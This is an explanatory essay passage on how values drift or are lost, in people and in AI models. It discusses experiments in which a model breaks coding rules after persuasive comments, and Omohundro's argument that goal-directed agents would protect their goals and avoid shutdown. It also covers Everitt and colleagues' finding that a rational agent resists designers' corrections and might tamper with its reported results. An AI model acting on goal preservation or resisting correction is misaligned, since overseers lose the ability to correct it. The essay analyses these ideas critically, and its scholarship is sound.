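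Saebo and colleagues call all of this goal drift, which need not involve any change in a model's own values. If GPT-5 mini does care about security, its violations are evidence that its values had not changed. The comments make this harder to judge, because some claimed to come from a security reviewer or the legal department, and a model that obeyed may have thought its employer had changed the rule. Part of the asymmetry may also come from the arguments, since it is difficult to write an argument for convenience that is exactly as persuasive as a warning about leaked passwords. Saebo and colleagues warn that they tested only three pairs of values, on small programs with somewhat contrived rules.

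The starting point matters as much here as it does with soldiers. The low drift rates in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* come from a simulation with 1,238 personas and 3,895 conversations. Each persona received the values of a participant in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. A separate model judged from the conversations which values each persona expressed. In their first two conversations, fewer than half of the personas clearly expressed the values they had received: about 44 percent with GPT-4o, 45 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32 percent with Gemma 4 E4B.

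When the researchers removed details such as age, country and religion from a smaller set of 82 personas, the figure for GPT-4o rose to 71 percent, while its drift rate rose slightly, from 1.9 to 3.7 percent. So a persona can be very stable in values that nobody gave it. The measured drift is also slightly too low, because each persona had only about six conversations, and the two used as the starting point are also counted in the whole history.

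### Change through training

These experiments did not alter the models' weights, so in a new conversation without the comments, we would expect GPT-5 mini to behave as it did at first. We can check any apparent change in a model by asking the same questions in a fresh conversation, without stored memories. If the change disappears, it came from the conversation. If it remains and the instructions are the same, someone has most likely changed the model.

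Bhatia and colleagues studied changes of the second kind by saving copies of four small models at intervals during training. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. *Drift magnitude* is the change in a position's average probability from the start to the end of a training stage. *Drift time* is the share of the stage that passes before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest value.

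Developers commonly train a model in two stages after it has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning it learns to imitate example answers, and in preference optimisation it learns to favour one of two answers over the other. When one model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly reaching its peak after only 9 percent of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial exercises, that probability rose by only 0.01, while its probability of giving an answer supportive of immigration rose by 0.15. These changes match the training examples, since about 72 percent of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. People had assembled both collections to teach models to follow instructions,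 but the model also picked up opinions from them.

Preference optimisation with two popular datasets changed the values much less, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the first stage generally sets a model's values. Their figures are slightly less clear, because one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. That change is not negligible, and it is larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration, though the comparison is rough because the topics differ.

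They think the effect is usually small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ far more in style than in opinion. To test this, they made 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides and trained models to favour one side. With DPO, a method that learns directly from the pairs, the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.53 when the preferred answers supported it. With PPO, which penalises a model for straying too far from its earlier version, the probability did not change. The second stage can therefore move a model's expressed values a long way if the preferred and rejected answers disagree and the training method allows it.

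All of these figures describe what a model writes when asked for its opinion. WildChat's neutral answers came from a chatbot known for avoiding controversial questions, so a model that imitates them may have learned to withhold its views on immigration rather than to hold neutral ones. Human questionnaires have a similar weakness, but we can usually also watch what people do. For a model, the nearest equivalent is to give it tasks in which its opinion would affect what it does, as the simulated fund and the programming exercises do.

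### What the size of a change leaves open

At twenty, a woman rates wealth at 5, family at 4, learning at 3 and justice at 2. After fifteen years of reading, travelling and arguing with her friends, she rates them at 2, 3, 4 and 5. Her profile correlation is −1, the lowest possible, and her average shift is 2. Her brother's ratings also start at 5, 4, 3 and 2, and his 2 is for loyalty to his employer. The company has studied which kinds of flattery work on him and uses them to raise that rating to 3 without his noticing. His profile correlation is 0.94 and his average shift is 0.25.

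Her values have moved much further than his by every measure, but she could explain each step and would probably defend it, while he doesn't know that his have changed. More precise measurement wouldn't help, because the numbers would be the same if somebody had manipulated her and he had come to respect his employer for good reasons. His change is also so small that a researcher could easily mistake it for a careless answer.

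## Telling value change from value loss

A person's values can change a lot without any being lost. The woman whose ratings reversed over fifteen years still rates wealth at 2, so she still cares about it, though less than before. Now suppose one of a man's four values, kindness to animals, falls from 1 to 0 while the others stay the same. His average shift is only 0.25, as small as the flattered brother's, but he has lost a value completely.

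### Kinds of loss

People talk about losing a value in several different situations, such as when another value replaces it. Suppose a soldier who was devoted to his regiment leaves the army and comes to care just as much about the hospice where he volunteers. Whether he has lost anything depends on what he cared about in the regiment. If it was looking after people who relied on him, he still cares about that, but if it was those particular men, the hospice doesn't replace them.

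A value can also fade without another taking its place. One effective altruist, who lives near San Francisco and sees extreme differences in wealth every day, worries about no longer feeling angry at them. No argument caused this, and no new concern replaced the old one. Such fading is easy for the person to miss, because there is no new enthusiasm to notice.

In other cases the value survives but its holder can no longer act on it. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear considers the Crow, a people of the northern Plains whose way of life centred on hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. A Crow warrior won honour by "counting coups", for example by striking an armed enemy with a stick before harming him, or by planting the stick in the ground and refusing to retreat behind it. By the mid-1880s the buffalo had disappeared, the Crow had moved onto a reservation, and the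 US government had forbidden war between tribes. The last great Crow chief, Plenty Coups, later said of this time, "After this nothing happened." Lear takes him to mean that the acts that made up a good Crow life had become impossible. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but with no enemy to hold off, he would not be planting a coup-stick. The Crow still admired courage, but with their old way of life gone, they no longer knew what it required of them.

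Severe depression may shrink a person's capacity to value anything. A woman who loves her garden, her choir and her daughter's visits may find one winter that none of them seems worth getting out of bed for. No new value has replaced them. She may still believe that her daughter matters and be distressed that she cannot feel it, which suggests that the value persists in some form. If her interest in all three returns when the depression lifts, it makes more sense to say that the illness suppressed her values than that she lost three values and later acquired three just like them. Dementia can also reduce what a person is able to care about, usually without recovery.

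These cases can look alike from outside because each person stops doing what they used to do. It helps to ask what would happen if the obstacle went away. A warrior who still valued courage in the old way would take up his coup-stick again if the old life returned, and the depressed woman may go back to her choir after treatment. But the effective altruist might move to a more equal city, read about poverty elsewhere and still feel little.

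### The argument that every change is a loss

According to one argument, any change in an agent's final values is a loss by the standard of the values it had before. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument about intelligent machines in 2008. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts, he started from microeconomic theory and predicted that an efficient goal-directed system, whatever its main goal, would try to improve its own efficiency, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For example, a machine whose goal is to win at chess will win more games next year if it keeps that goal. If its goal changes, it will stop trying to win, so the change makes things worse by the standard of its present goal.

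Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put this argument into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. Their agent acts in steps. A utility function rates each step from 0 to 1, and the agent tries to maximise the expected total, giving less weight to later steps:

total = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

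With each action, the agent also chooses its utility function for the next step, either keeping the current one or replacing it.

In one example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a program and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. It could choose a function that rates every situation at 1. Suppose that if it keeps its present function, it will average 0.6 per step by that function. If it switches, it will average 1 by the new function but only 0.1 by the old one, because it will no longer care which moves it makes. Whether it switches depends on how it scores the two futures.

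| Kind of agent | Score for keeping the goal | Score for switching | What it does |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hedonistic: rates each future step by the goal it will have then | 0.6 | 1 | Switches |
| Ignorant: rates the future by its present goal, but assumes it will go on playing as it does now | 0.6 | 0.6 | Has no preference, so may switch by accident |
| Realistic: rates the future by its present goal and foresees how switching would change its play | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps its goal |

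If γ is 0.9 and each average holds at every step, the totals are ten times these scores. The hedonistic agent then expects 10 from switching, the highest total possible, and would expect the same however badly it played afterwards. The ignorant agent may change itself through carelessness. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, which changes the rover's later behaviour just as rewriting its code would.

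People who expect their values to change less than they will are in roughly the ignorant agent's position. Parfit's young Russian resembles the realistic agent, because he judges the future by his present ideals, foresees how he will act once he has lost them, and legally binds himself in advance.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is the best possible by its first utility function, then any policy it later gives itself will choose actions that are exactly as good by that function. The agent may still alter itself, for example to calculate faster, as long as its actions remain as good by its first utility function. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one of the best policies never modifies itself, which left open what the others might do.

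The theorem requires an ideal planner that knows exactly what each change to itself would do. It covers only changes the agent makes, and only situations the agent reaches by following its policy. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on how it has modified itself. The agent therefore can't value keeping its goal as an end in itself, and its goal can affect the world only through its actions.

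That assumption excludes many ordinary cases. The young Russian thinks his ideals are essential to him, so he would count losing them as a loss even if the peasants got the land anyway. In other cases, a person can better achieve his present goal by giving it up. A man who wants only his own happiness may well be happier if he comes to love other people for their own sake, because they can tell whether he does.

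Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't show that the original goal was good. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent whose goal is supposed to improve as it learns may turn itself into one that no longer learns. They also note that the theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

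The argument is also about how well things go, by the old standard, with and without the change, which is different from whether a value has disappeared. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a man cares about penguins but has no way of helping them. If he stops caring, he has lost a value, but the penguins are no worse off. The Crow kept their admiration for courage, yet by the standard of the old warrior life nearly everything had gone wrong.

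### Whether giving up a goal is a mistake

Everitt and colleagues define their realistic agent as one that judges the future by its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to do this. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument is supposed to work for any goal, so it can appeal only to means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that abandoning a goal does not violate means-rationality, because an agent that does so never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

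In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day, she can press a button to preserve this goal, which she will otherwise lose overnight. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall half painted, but she no longer wants it to be blue, so she isn't failing to do anything her goals require. There seems to be no moment at which she makes a mistake.

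The obvious objection is that she makes the mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and needs to keep the goal to get one. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that it would normally be means-irrational for her to get rid of something she needs, such as her brush, but they think the goal itself is an exception. Getting rid of the brush could leave her with a goal she cannot achieve, but giving up the goal could not, because by the time the wall goes unpainted, painting it is no longer her goal.

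A critic replies that whether someone is irrational depends on whether they took the necessary means to their goal at the time, not on whether they achieved it. Marian didn't take those means, so she was irrational. If she had done everything right and a storm had washed off the paint, she would have had no blue wall, but she wouldn't have been irrational. She would have been irrational if she had thrown away her brush, even if a neighbour had then happened to paint the wall blue.

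The critic seems right if Marian simply wants the wall to be blue. But some desires depend on the person's continuing to have them. A man who plans to eat curry on Friday usually wants it only because he expects to fancy it then, and if he goes off curry on Thursday, nothing has gone wrong. Southan, Ward and Semler's argument fits his case well, but not that of the young Russian, who wanted the peasants to have the land whether or not he would still care about them. His visit to the lawyer is good evidence of that.

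Others object that an aim someone could drop with complete indifference is hardly a goal at all, just as we would doubt a man who said his goal was to finish a report but didn't mind whether it got finished. But an agent quite unlike us could conceivably pursue an end for its own sake without being attached to having that end. Most people, though, are attached to having their deepest values.

The timing argument does not imply that agents will abandon their goals, since they may have other reasons to keep them, such as their own well-being or a belief that the goal is morally important. And even if Marian was perfectly rational throughout, she still ends up with only half the wall blue, which is a loss by the standard she had on the first day.

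### A bias towards keeping desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what an agent would probably do if we knew nothing about its desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we treat as a random draw from all possible desires. On average, we expect her to like each possible outcome as much as any other, and knowing how much she likes one doesn't help us predict how much she likes the others.

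Suppose that Sia first decides whether to keep or change her desires, and then chooses between two prizes, A and B. If she changes her desires, she will certainly choose B. If she cares only about which prize she gets, she is as likely to prefer A as B. If she prefers B, changing makes no difference to her, and if she prefers A, she will keep her desires, so she has nothing to gain by changing in either case.

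Sia may also care about whether her desires change. There are three possible endings: she keeps her desires and takes prize A, she keeps them and takes prize B, or she changes them and takes B. If we draw her liking for each ending independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite. She keeps her desires in two of the three, so the probability that she will keep them is two thirds. Gallow claims only that it is above one half, which follows from weaker assumptions. With ten prizes instead of two, and a changed Sia who would certainly take one particular prize, the probability would be ten in eleven. Keeping her desires lets Sia take whichever prize she now likes best, whereas changing them leaves her with a single outcome. For much the same reason, Gallow finds that she will tend to favour choices that leave her more choices later.

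One reader of Gallow's draft doubted that Sia's likings for different outcomes would be independent, since outcomes share features. If she loves prize B, she will probably like both of the endings in which she gets it. But the bias remains even if her likings aren't independent. Suppose her liking for an ending is the sum of her liking for the prize and for keeping or changing her desires. If she is as likely to prefer keeping them as changing them, she will keep them at least half the time for that reason alone. She will also keep them when she would slightly rather change but strongly prefers prize A.

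Gallow does not think the bias holds in every decision. Suppose Sia wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing it will make her want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing that one will make her want only to press the left. If she has three presses remaining and starts with the left, she will press it twice. If she starts with the right, which leaves her desires as they are, she will press the left only once. So she achieves her current goal better by pressing the button that changes it. In Everitt and colleagues' model, she could have pressed the left-hand button and kept her goal, because their agent chooses its action and its next goal separately. Real agents often can't choose the two separately. For example, someone may only be able to help the poor by taking a job that will gradually make him care less about them.

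Gallow finds the preservation of desires the most plausible of the means that Omohundro and, later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected almost any intelligent agent to pursue. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. But he can't say how common the favourable decisions are, and a result of "more likely than not" in a simple case does not establish a general law. The result also helps little in judging a person, because we usually know a lot about what people want.

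Most agents also want more than one thing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a means to one of an agent's goals may not serve its goals taken together, so we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing all its goals and how much weight each has. The paper is about self-preservation, but the point applies equally to preserving values. A change in a final value is usually a loss by the standard of that value, but the earlier self may have welcomed it given everything else it valued. For example, someone who rids himself of ambition because it made him neglect his friends may have made a very good decision by the standard of everything he valued at the time, including his ambition.

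### Letting values drift

Some people think we shouldn't resist value drift at all. One of them argues that people hold their values because circumstances led them to, so if the circumstances change, we should let the values change too. He sees values as patterns we notice afterwards in what people do, rather than things a person possesses and might lose. He thinks the wish to keep them fixed comes mainly from attachment to what we value now and fear of impermanence. He adds that we would be troubled to see racists arranging incentives to keep one another racist despite contrary evidence, and that effective altruists should be equally wary of doing the same to preserve their own beliefs.

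The comparison with racists is a good warning against resisting change by shielding people from evidence. But the young Russian can put his land beyond his own reach and still read arguments against socialism. The claim about patterns matters less than it seems, because even if a man's kindness is only a pattern in what he does, the pattern can stop, and the people he was kind to will notice.

The main objection is that the argument applies to every value, since all values have causes that might have been different. If this were a reason not to preserve one value, it would be a reason not to preserve any, including the wish not to cause suffering. Someone who followed the advice consistently would have no objection to becoming an agent that cared about nothing. One critic who makes this objection says he is content to have got his values by luck, just as the winner of a race doesn't agonise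 over the other runners who might have won.

The defender replies that he was describing how minds adapt to their surroundings, not telling anyone what to do. That answers the objection but leaves his conclusion unsupported, because a description of how values change can't show that we should let them change. Resisting a change is also one of the ways minds adapt. If a woman feels her sympathy for the homeless fading and starts volunteering at a shelter to keep it, her effort is as much a part of how her values develop as the fading was.

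A better case for tolerating drift is that nobody should want to keep the values they had at six, and many people look back on unplanned changes with relief. How much harm drift does also depends on how much the agent can do. If a machine ran the world's economy, a change in its final values could affect everyone, but when an ordinary person loses interest in a popular cause, plenty of others will carry on with it. These are reasons to accept many changes, but they don't help us decide which changes are losses.

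### What the old value protected

A practical way to tell value change from value loss is to ask what the old value led the agent to protect or pursue, and whether anything in the later agent still leads it to do so. To answer the first question, we need evidence from before the change. To answer the second, we need a situation in which the thing is under threat and the agent would have to give something up to protect it.

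Suppose the young Russian's letters show that he cared about the peasants' hunger and saw giving away the land as a way to end it. Twenty years later, the harvest is bad. If the landowner forgives the rents and sells his carriage to buy grain, he still holds the value behind his socialism, even if he now calls it Christian duty. If he collects the rents as usual, he has lost that value, however fondly he speaks of his youth. If the government feeds the peasants, their safety doesn't show that he still cares.

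The hospital could test its retrained model in a similar way. The model's preference for plain speaking kept patients from making decisions without understanding their condition. To check whether it still protects them, the hospital could give it a letter from a patient who wants to stop treatment because she wrongly believes she is cured. If the model comforts her but makes sure she learns the truth, it has changed its manner and kept much of what mattered, whereas congratulating her on her recovery would show that the protection has been lost.

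A value will often survive in part. The soldier at the hospice still looks after people who depend on him, but he may no longer do anything for his old comrades. Comparing the latest values with the earliest ones also matters, because small changes add up. When a value turns out to have had no real object, like the woman's concern to feed her grandfather's ghost, there may be no clear answer to whether it changed or was lost.

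Not every lost value should be regretted. With luck, the man who used to take part in racist attacks no longer has any value that protects what his hatred protected. Some losses are unavoidable, though an agent may still protect much of what the lost value protected. A Crow warrior's courage protected his people and their land, and Plenty Coups went on defending both in old age by travelling to Washington to argue with senators. But nothing he did there could count as planting a coup-stick, and no later value replaced the honour of doing that.

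## Judging by how the change came about

Suppose Parfit's landowner no longer cares about the peasants and now cares a great deal about his estate. We can't tell from this change alone whether the new value is his own. He might have come to love the land over ten years of learning to farm. Or his neighbours, who wanted an ally against land reform, might have pressed their views on him over dinner until he shared them. Under a process test, whether the value is his own depends on how he acquired it, not on what it is, so the test can give opposite verdicts on two men who love their estates equally.

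Hyun's *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (1999) proposes that a person's values are authentic only if their history is free of coercion, manipulation and the like. Coercion means getting someone to do something by means of a threat (1000-Word Philosophy, *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, 2019). It is less of a concern here because a threat can change what someone does without changing what they value, as when a robber makes a woman hand over her wallet. Manipulation can change both. But many values change without coercion or manipulation, and a test based on how values changed has to cover those cases too.

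### Opting, converting and drifting

Nobody set out to change the effective altruist who stopped feeling angry at inequality after living beside great wealth. In *Opting*, an earlier version of *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit provides terms for changes like this. She describes three ways people come to lead a different life, with different basic beliefs and desires.

A person opts when she makes a choice that she knows will change her in this way and that she can't take back. She thinks she has at least two real alternatives, and she goes on using the one she rejected as a measure of how her life has gone. Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, may be an example. A convert also knows that her life is about to change, but she feels she has no choice, and she comes to see her former life as wrong or wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was a convert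 when he went to live as a peasant among peasants. She thinks the composer Gustav Mahler made something closer to an ordinary decision when he became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career.

A drifter knows that she is making decisions but doesn't realize that any of them is big. She can see only in retrospect that a series of small steps determined the shape of her life. Ullmann-Margalit's example is Effi Briest, the heroine of a German novel, whose brief affair with an officer has catastrophic consequences. Anna Karenina opted rather than drifted, because she knew what she was doing when she left her husband for Vronsky.

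| | Does she think she has a real choice? | Does she know that it will change her life? |
|---|---|---|
| Opting | Yes | Yes |
| Converting | No | Yes |
| Drifting | Yes | No |

Drifting in this sense still involves choice. A young lawyer who defends tenants might take one case for a landlord because the rent on her office is due, take a second because the first went well, and then join with a partner who brings in more landlord cases. She has a reason for each step but none for becoming someone who sides with landlords, because she never considered that change. If her sympathies change along the way, her values have drifted.

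Ullmann-Margalit thinks it reasonable to break a big decision into small steps where possible. A woman who is unsure about marrying a man might live with him first, and a professor with an offer from a foreign university might go for a term and then for a year. An observer could mistake either of them for a drifter, but unlike a drifter, they know what the steps may lead to, so after each step they can ask whether they like what they are becoming. They still need to be careful. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that commitment can grow step by step until people find themselves locked into a career or marriage they never definitely decided on.

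The effective altruist's case is close to drifting, though it involved even less choice. A decision about where to live is not a decision about how much to mind inequality. Emigrants may be in a similar position. *Choosing for changing selves I* mentions research by Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. Someone may therefore choose a new country, knowing that the move is momentous, and still drift into its values.

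The effective altruist did not object to learning more and coming to value different things as a result, but this change felt like simply getting used to something. One critic replied that the values had not changed, only the conditions in which they showed, because someone whose values had really changed wouldn't be worried. The worry does suggest that some concern remained, but that worry may fade too. The change is suspect because seeing rich and poor side by side every day is no evidence that the difference between them matters less.

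We might conclude that a value is an agent's own if the agent reached it through reasons, and not if it had some other cause. Ullmann-Margalit similarly says that we expect reasons to guide opting, whereas causes and motives usually prevail in conversion. But reasons and other causes can work together. In *Changing one's mind*, Ben-Menahem (2020) imagines a teenager who respects her mother and discovers her secretly eating on a religious fast day. The discovery is not an argument against religion, but it may start the girl thinking, and she may end up leaving the faith for reasons.

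Ullmann-Margalit later claimed that nobody can have reasons for choosing their most basic values, because all reasoning about values has to start from them. Ben-Menahem rejects this claim too. She thinks our values are more like scientific theories, which people revise when the consequences turn out to be unacceptable. The claim would be true if values were instead like the axioms of geometry, from which everything else follows. If Ben-Menahem is right, a process test has to cover the whole course of a change, not only what set it off.

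### Working towards a new value

People can also set out to acquire a value. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls this *aspiration*. An aspirant doesn't yet fully see what is good about the thing she is trying to care about. Callard distinguishes her from someone who already sees why a preference is worth cultivating, such as a person who wants to be healthy and joins a gym hoping to come to like exercise.

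One of Callard's examples is a pair of students in a music class, named Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019). Brad wants a good grade and doesn't mind how he gets it. Jane wants a good grade too, but she also wants to love music for its own sake, and she would refuse any short cut that got her the grade without bringing her closer to loving music. She doesn't yet love music that way, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens to the end of a symphony, which nobody who already loved music would need to do.

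Callard argues that Jane listens to music for a *proleptic reason*, one that anticipates a value she has only partly grasped. Saying that she listens because music is valuable in itself would credit her with a love she doesn't yet have, but if she listened only for the grade and the chocolate, her motive would be the same as Brad's. A proleptic reason reflects both what appeals to Jane now and what will move her once she loves music. She knows that her grasp of music's value is incomplete, and she listens to improve it.

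This is supposed to explain how acquiring a value can be rational. The values Jane already holds give her a reason to pass the class but none to become a music lover, and values she will only hold later can't give her a reason to begin. Her partial grasp of music's value gives her something to act on now, and each concert is a chance to correct it, so Callard can treat the process as a kind of learning. In an earlier article, *Proleptic Reasons*, she concludes that some reasons can't be derived from a person's current desires, however well the person thinks them through. The account also fits the way many people become parents. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason explains that they imagine having children, spend time with other people's, and get used to the idea gradually and unevenly.

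Katsafanas agrees that people do all this but doubts that it takes a special kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outside, clearing his head and having a challenge, so he kept at it and tried to make himself enjoy it. Running became easier, he noticed things in it he had missed, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. He had good enough reasons to run at every stage, though they were different by the end. Jane's reasons may be equally ordinary. She can say that music seems valuable to her, that people she respects love it, and that she would like to understand why. She can't say much more, but people often act with a poor understanding of their own goals. Someone who argues with a friend about who was at fault may not realise how much of the quarrel comes from an old jealousy.

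Katsafanas also denies that we need two-sided reasons to explain how Jane's motives combine. A good athlete wants both real opposition and to win. These aren't separate aims, since he wouldn't be satisfied by beating children or by stuffing his shoes with rocks. Yet nobody thinks his reason for seeking strong opponents is a special kind of reason. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, is harsher, objecting that only one side of a proleptic reason is a reason the agent has.

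Katsafanas seems to be right that Jane has ordinary reasons to go on listening. But this makes little difference to whether her love of music will be her own, because on either account she acquires it through her own efforts and with some idea of what she is doing. The philosopher Kate Manne has a more relevant objection. According to the magazine The Point, she criticised Callard for championing aspiration without accounting for its pernicious forms. A lonely man might sense something fine in the comradeship of a racist gang, go to its meetings, copy the older members and work at feeling their contempt. He is as much an aspirant as Jane, and his hatred may well be his own. If it is, he is to blame for it.

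### Being able to turn back

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, depending on how much control people have while their values are changing. She is judging the process, as people do when they call a government legitimate because of how it came to power and not because they like its policies. On her account, a change is more legitimate the more people determine it themselves, and the better able they are to slow, stop or redirect it.

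Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz, including Daniel and Elsa. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and comes to love the music as much as the friend who introduced him to it. He could have given up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to produce it in its members. Even if she went to the first meetings freely, the cult then exploits her psychological weaknesses. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. Both end up with the same value, so the value itself can't explain the difference.

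Finley watches videos that a website recommends, many of them about jazz, and within a few weeks is obsessed with it. Unlike Daniel, Finley had no inkling beforehand that jazz might be worth loving. The company designed its system mainly to make money, not to broaden anyone's tastes, and such systems can encourage compulsive watching, which makes it harder to stop and reflect. But Finley wasn't drugged and could have closed the website. Ammann thinks the case has some features of both legitimate and illegitimate change, and she concludes that self-determination can't fully explain what makes a change legitimate.

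One critic objects that some good changes cannot be interrupted, and compares them to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway would be dangerous. He suggests that such a change may be acceptable if the person approves of it beforehand and would still approve if she knew much more. Ammann has some sympathy for this objection, but she doubts that there is a single answer to what a better-informed version of someone would approve of, and in practice we don't know what that person would say. She accepts that her test will rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. But she thinks that giving up this requirement would risk much worse.

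This reply works for the button, because pressing it would change people who had never agreed to the change. It works less well for someone who chooses to cross the bridge. Ullmann-Margalit's opters make irreversible changes more deliberately than almost anyone else makes changes. A woman who decides to have a child after years of thought can't stop halfway through becoming a mother, but it would be strange to say that her love for the child was less her own than Daniel's love of jazz. The opters would pass Ammann's test, and Elsa would still fail it, if we amended it to require that people be able to turn back until they reach a point of no return, and that they recognise that point when they come to it.

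We also need to specify when the person must be able to stop. After a year in the cult, Elsa may be free to leave, but by then she doesn't want to. Daniel doesn't want to stop loving jazz either. So their freedom at the end doesn't distinguish them, and we have to ask what each could have done while they still had doubts. Being able to stop also isn't enough if the person never noticed the change. The effective altruist could have resisted the change only by noticing it before the anger had gone.

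### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case in which two people differ only in how they came by their values. Ann and Beth teach philosophy at the same university and are equally talented. Ann values her work above everything else and formed this attitude herself over many years. Beth works shorter hours because she cares about other things too. The dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and then has Beth brainwashed, without her knowledge, into having the same values. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm, but she thinks it over and wholeheartedly approves.

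If Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, the difference must lie in their pasts, since they now think and feel alike. 1000-Word Philosophy notes that many people take cases like Beth's to show that moral responsibility depends on a person's history. But a person may be responsible for what she does even when the values she acts on are not her own. We might praise Beth for a brilliant paper and still think that the devotion behind it was put into her by the dean.

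One explanation of what went wrong is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mind. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* calls such accounts "bypassing" views. If the dean had argued with Beth about the importance of philosophy, she could have weighed what he said and rejected it, but the brainwashing gave her no such opportunity.

Some philosophers think we can judge whether a desire is an agent's own without looking at how it arose. Noggle (1995), in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, describes a man, Jack, whom a psychologist kidnaps and conditions to have a strong urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees someone wearing a necktie. Jill has the same urge because she wants to show respect, and in her culture people in mourning wear ties and the polite way to greet them is to bark. We can tell that Jack's urge is foreign to him without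 knowing about the kidnapping, because it doesn't fit with anything else he cares about. These philosophers therefore propose that a desire belongs to an agent if it is part of a coherent set of attitudes. This test doesn't help with Beth, because the new values the dean's psychologists gave her fit together as well as Ann's do.

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test that considers a person's past but leaves the verdict to her. Roughly, a value is her own if she would not feel alienated from it on learning how she came to have it, provided nothing was distorting her reflection at the time. Suppose someone shows Beth the dean's file. If she is horrified and can no longer sit down to work without thinking of it, then by this test her devotion to philosophy is not her own. The test also seems to give the right answer about the man whose employer used flattery to make him more loyal,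 since he would probably be disgusted to find out. The effective altruist already knows how the anger faded and dislikes it.

But Beth may read the file and not mind. She now values philosophy above everything else, so she might even be grateful to the dean. Her gratitude would come from the values he gave her, just as the parent approved of a nudge only because it had worked. Christman can reply that the brainwashing is still distorting her reflection. That may be true, but then we have to decide which influences distort reflection before we can use the test, and whether Beth feels alienated no longer settles whether her values are her own.

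The test can also err in the other direction. A woman who has loved opera for thirty years might feel ashamed to learn from her old diaries that she first went to impress her employer's wife. It would be harsh to say that her love of opera isn't really hers because of that shame.

Harry Frankfurt's theory is about whether a person wants to have the desires that move her. He replied to cases like Beth's that the origins of those desires don't matter. The philosopher Taylor Cyr calls theories like Frankfurt's "structuralist", because they depend only on how a person's mind is organised when she acts. Frankfurt accepted that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, she would be responsible for what she did because of it. His reason was that circumstances beyond our control shape everyone's character.

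This is hard to accept about Beth on the first morning after her values changed. In Cyr's example, someone does something terrible, and we discover that brainwashers had recently convinced him it was the best thing to do. Most of us would not think he had acted freely, however much he approved of his own motives. Hyun argues more generally that indoctrination can also produce a person's desires about her own desires.

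Frankfurt's reply becomes more convincing the longer someone has lived with the changed value. Twenty years later, Beth might have known about the dean for a long time, turned down easier jobs, and argued with her students about whether philosophy is worth devoting a life to. It would then be odd to insist that her devotion is still the dean's and not her own. We can accept this without agreeing with Frankfurt, because those twenty years are part of her history too. Someone who thinks that history matters can say that a value others forced on a person may become her own if she later has a real chance to question it and chooses to keep it.

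Parfit's Replica on Mars is another difficult case for historical tests, because a machine gave him all his attachments in a moment. If owning a value requires having formed it in the right way, none of his values are his own. If it requires only that the value wasn't formed in the wrong way, they may all be his, because the machine didn't override anything he already cared about. The psychologists did remove values Beth already had. That seems to be much of why her case is worse than his, so the weaker requirement is more plausible.

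### Desires that shrink to fit

Someone deliberately changed Beth's values, but values can also change in a troubling way when nobody intends it. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to describe what he called *adaptive preferences*, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. For example, a girl might grow up in a village where no woman has ever gone to university. She longs to go when she is ten, but by twenty she says that study is a waste of time. Nobody brainwashed her, and she may be content.

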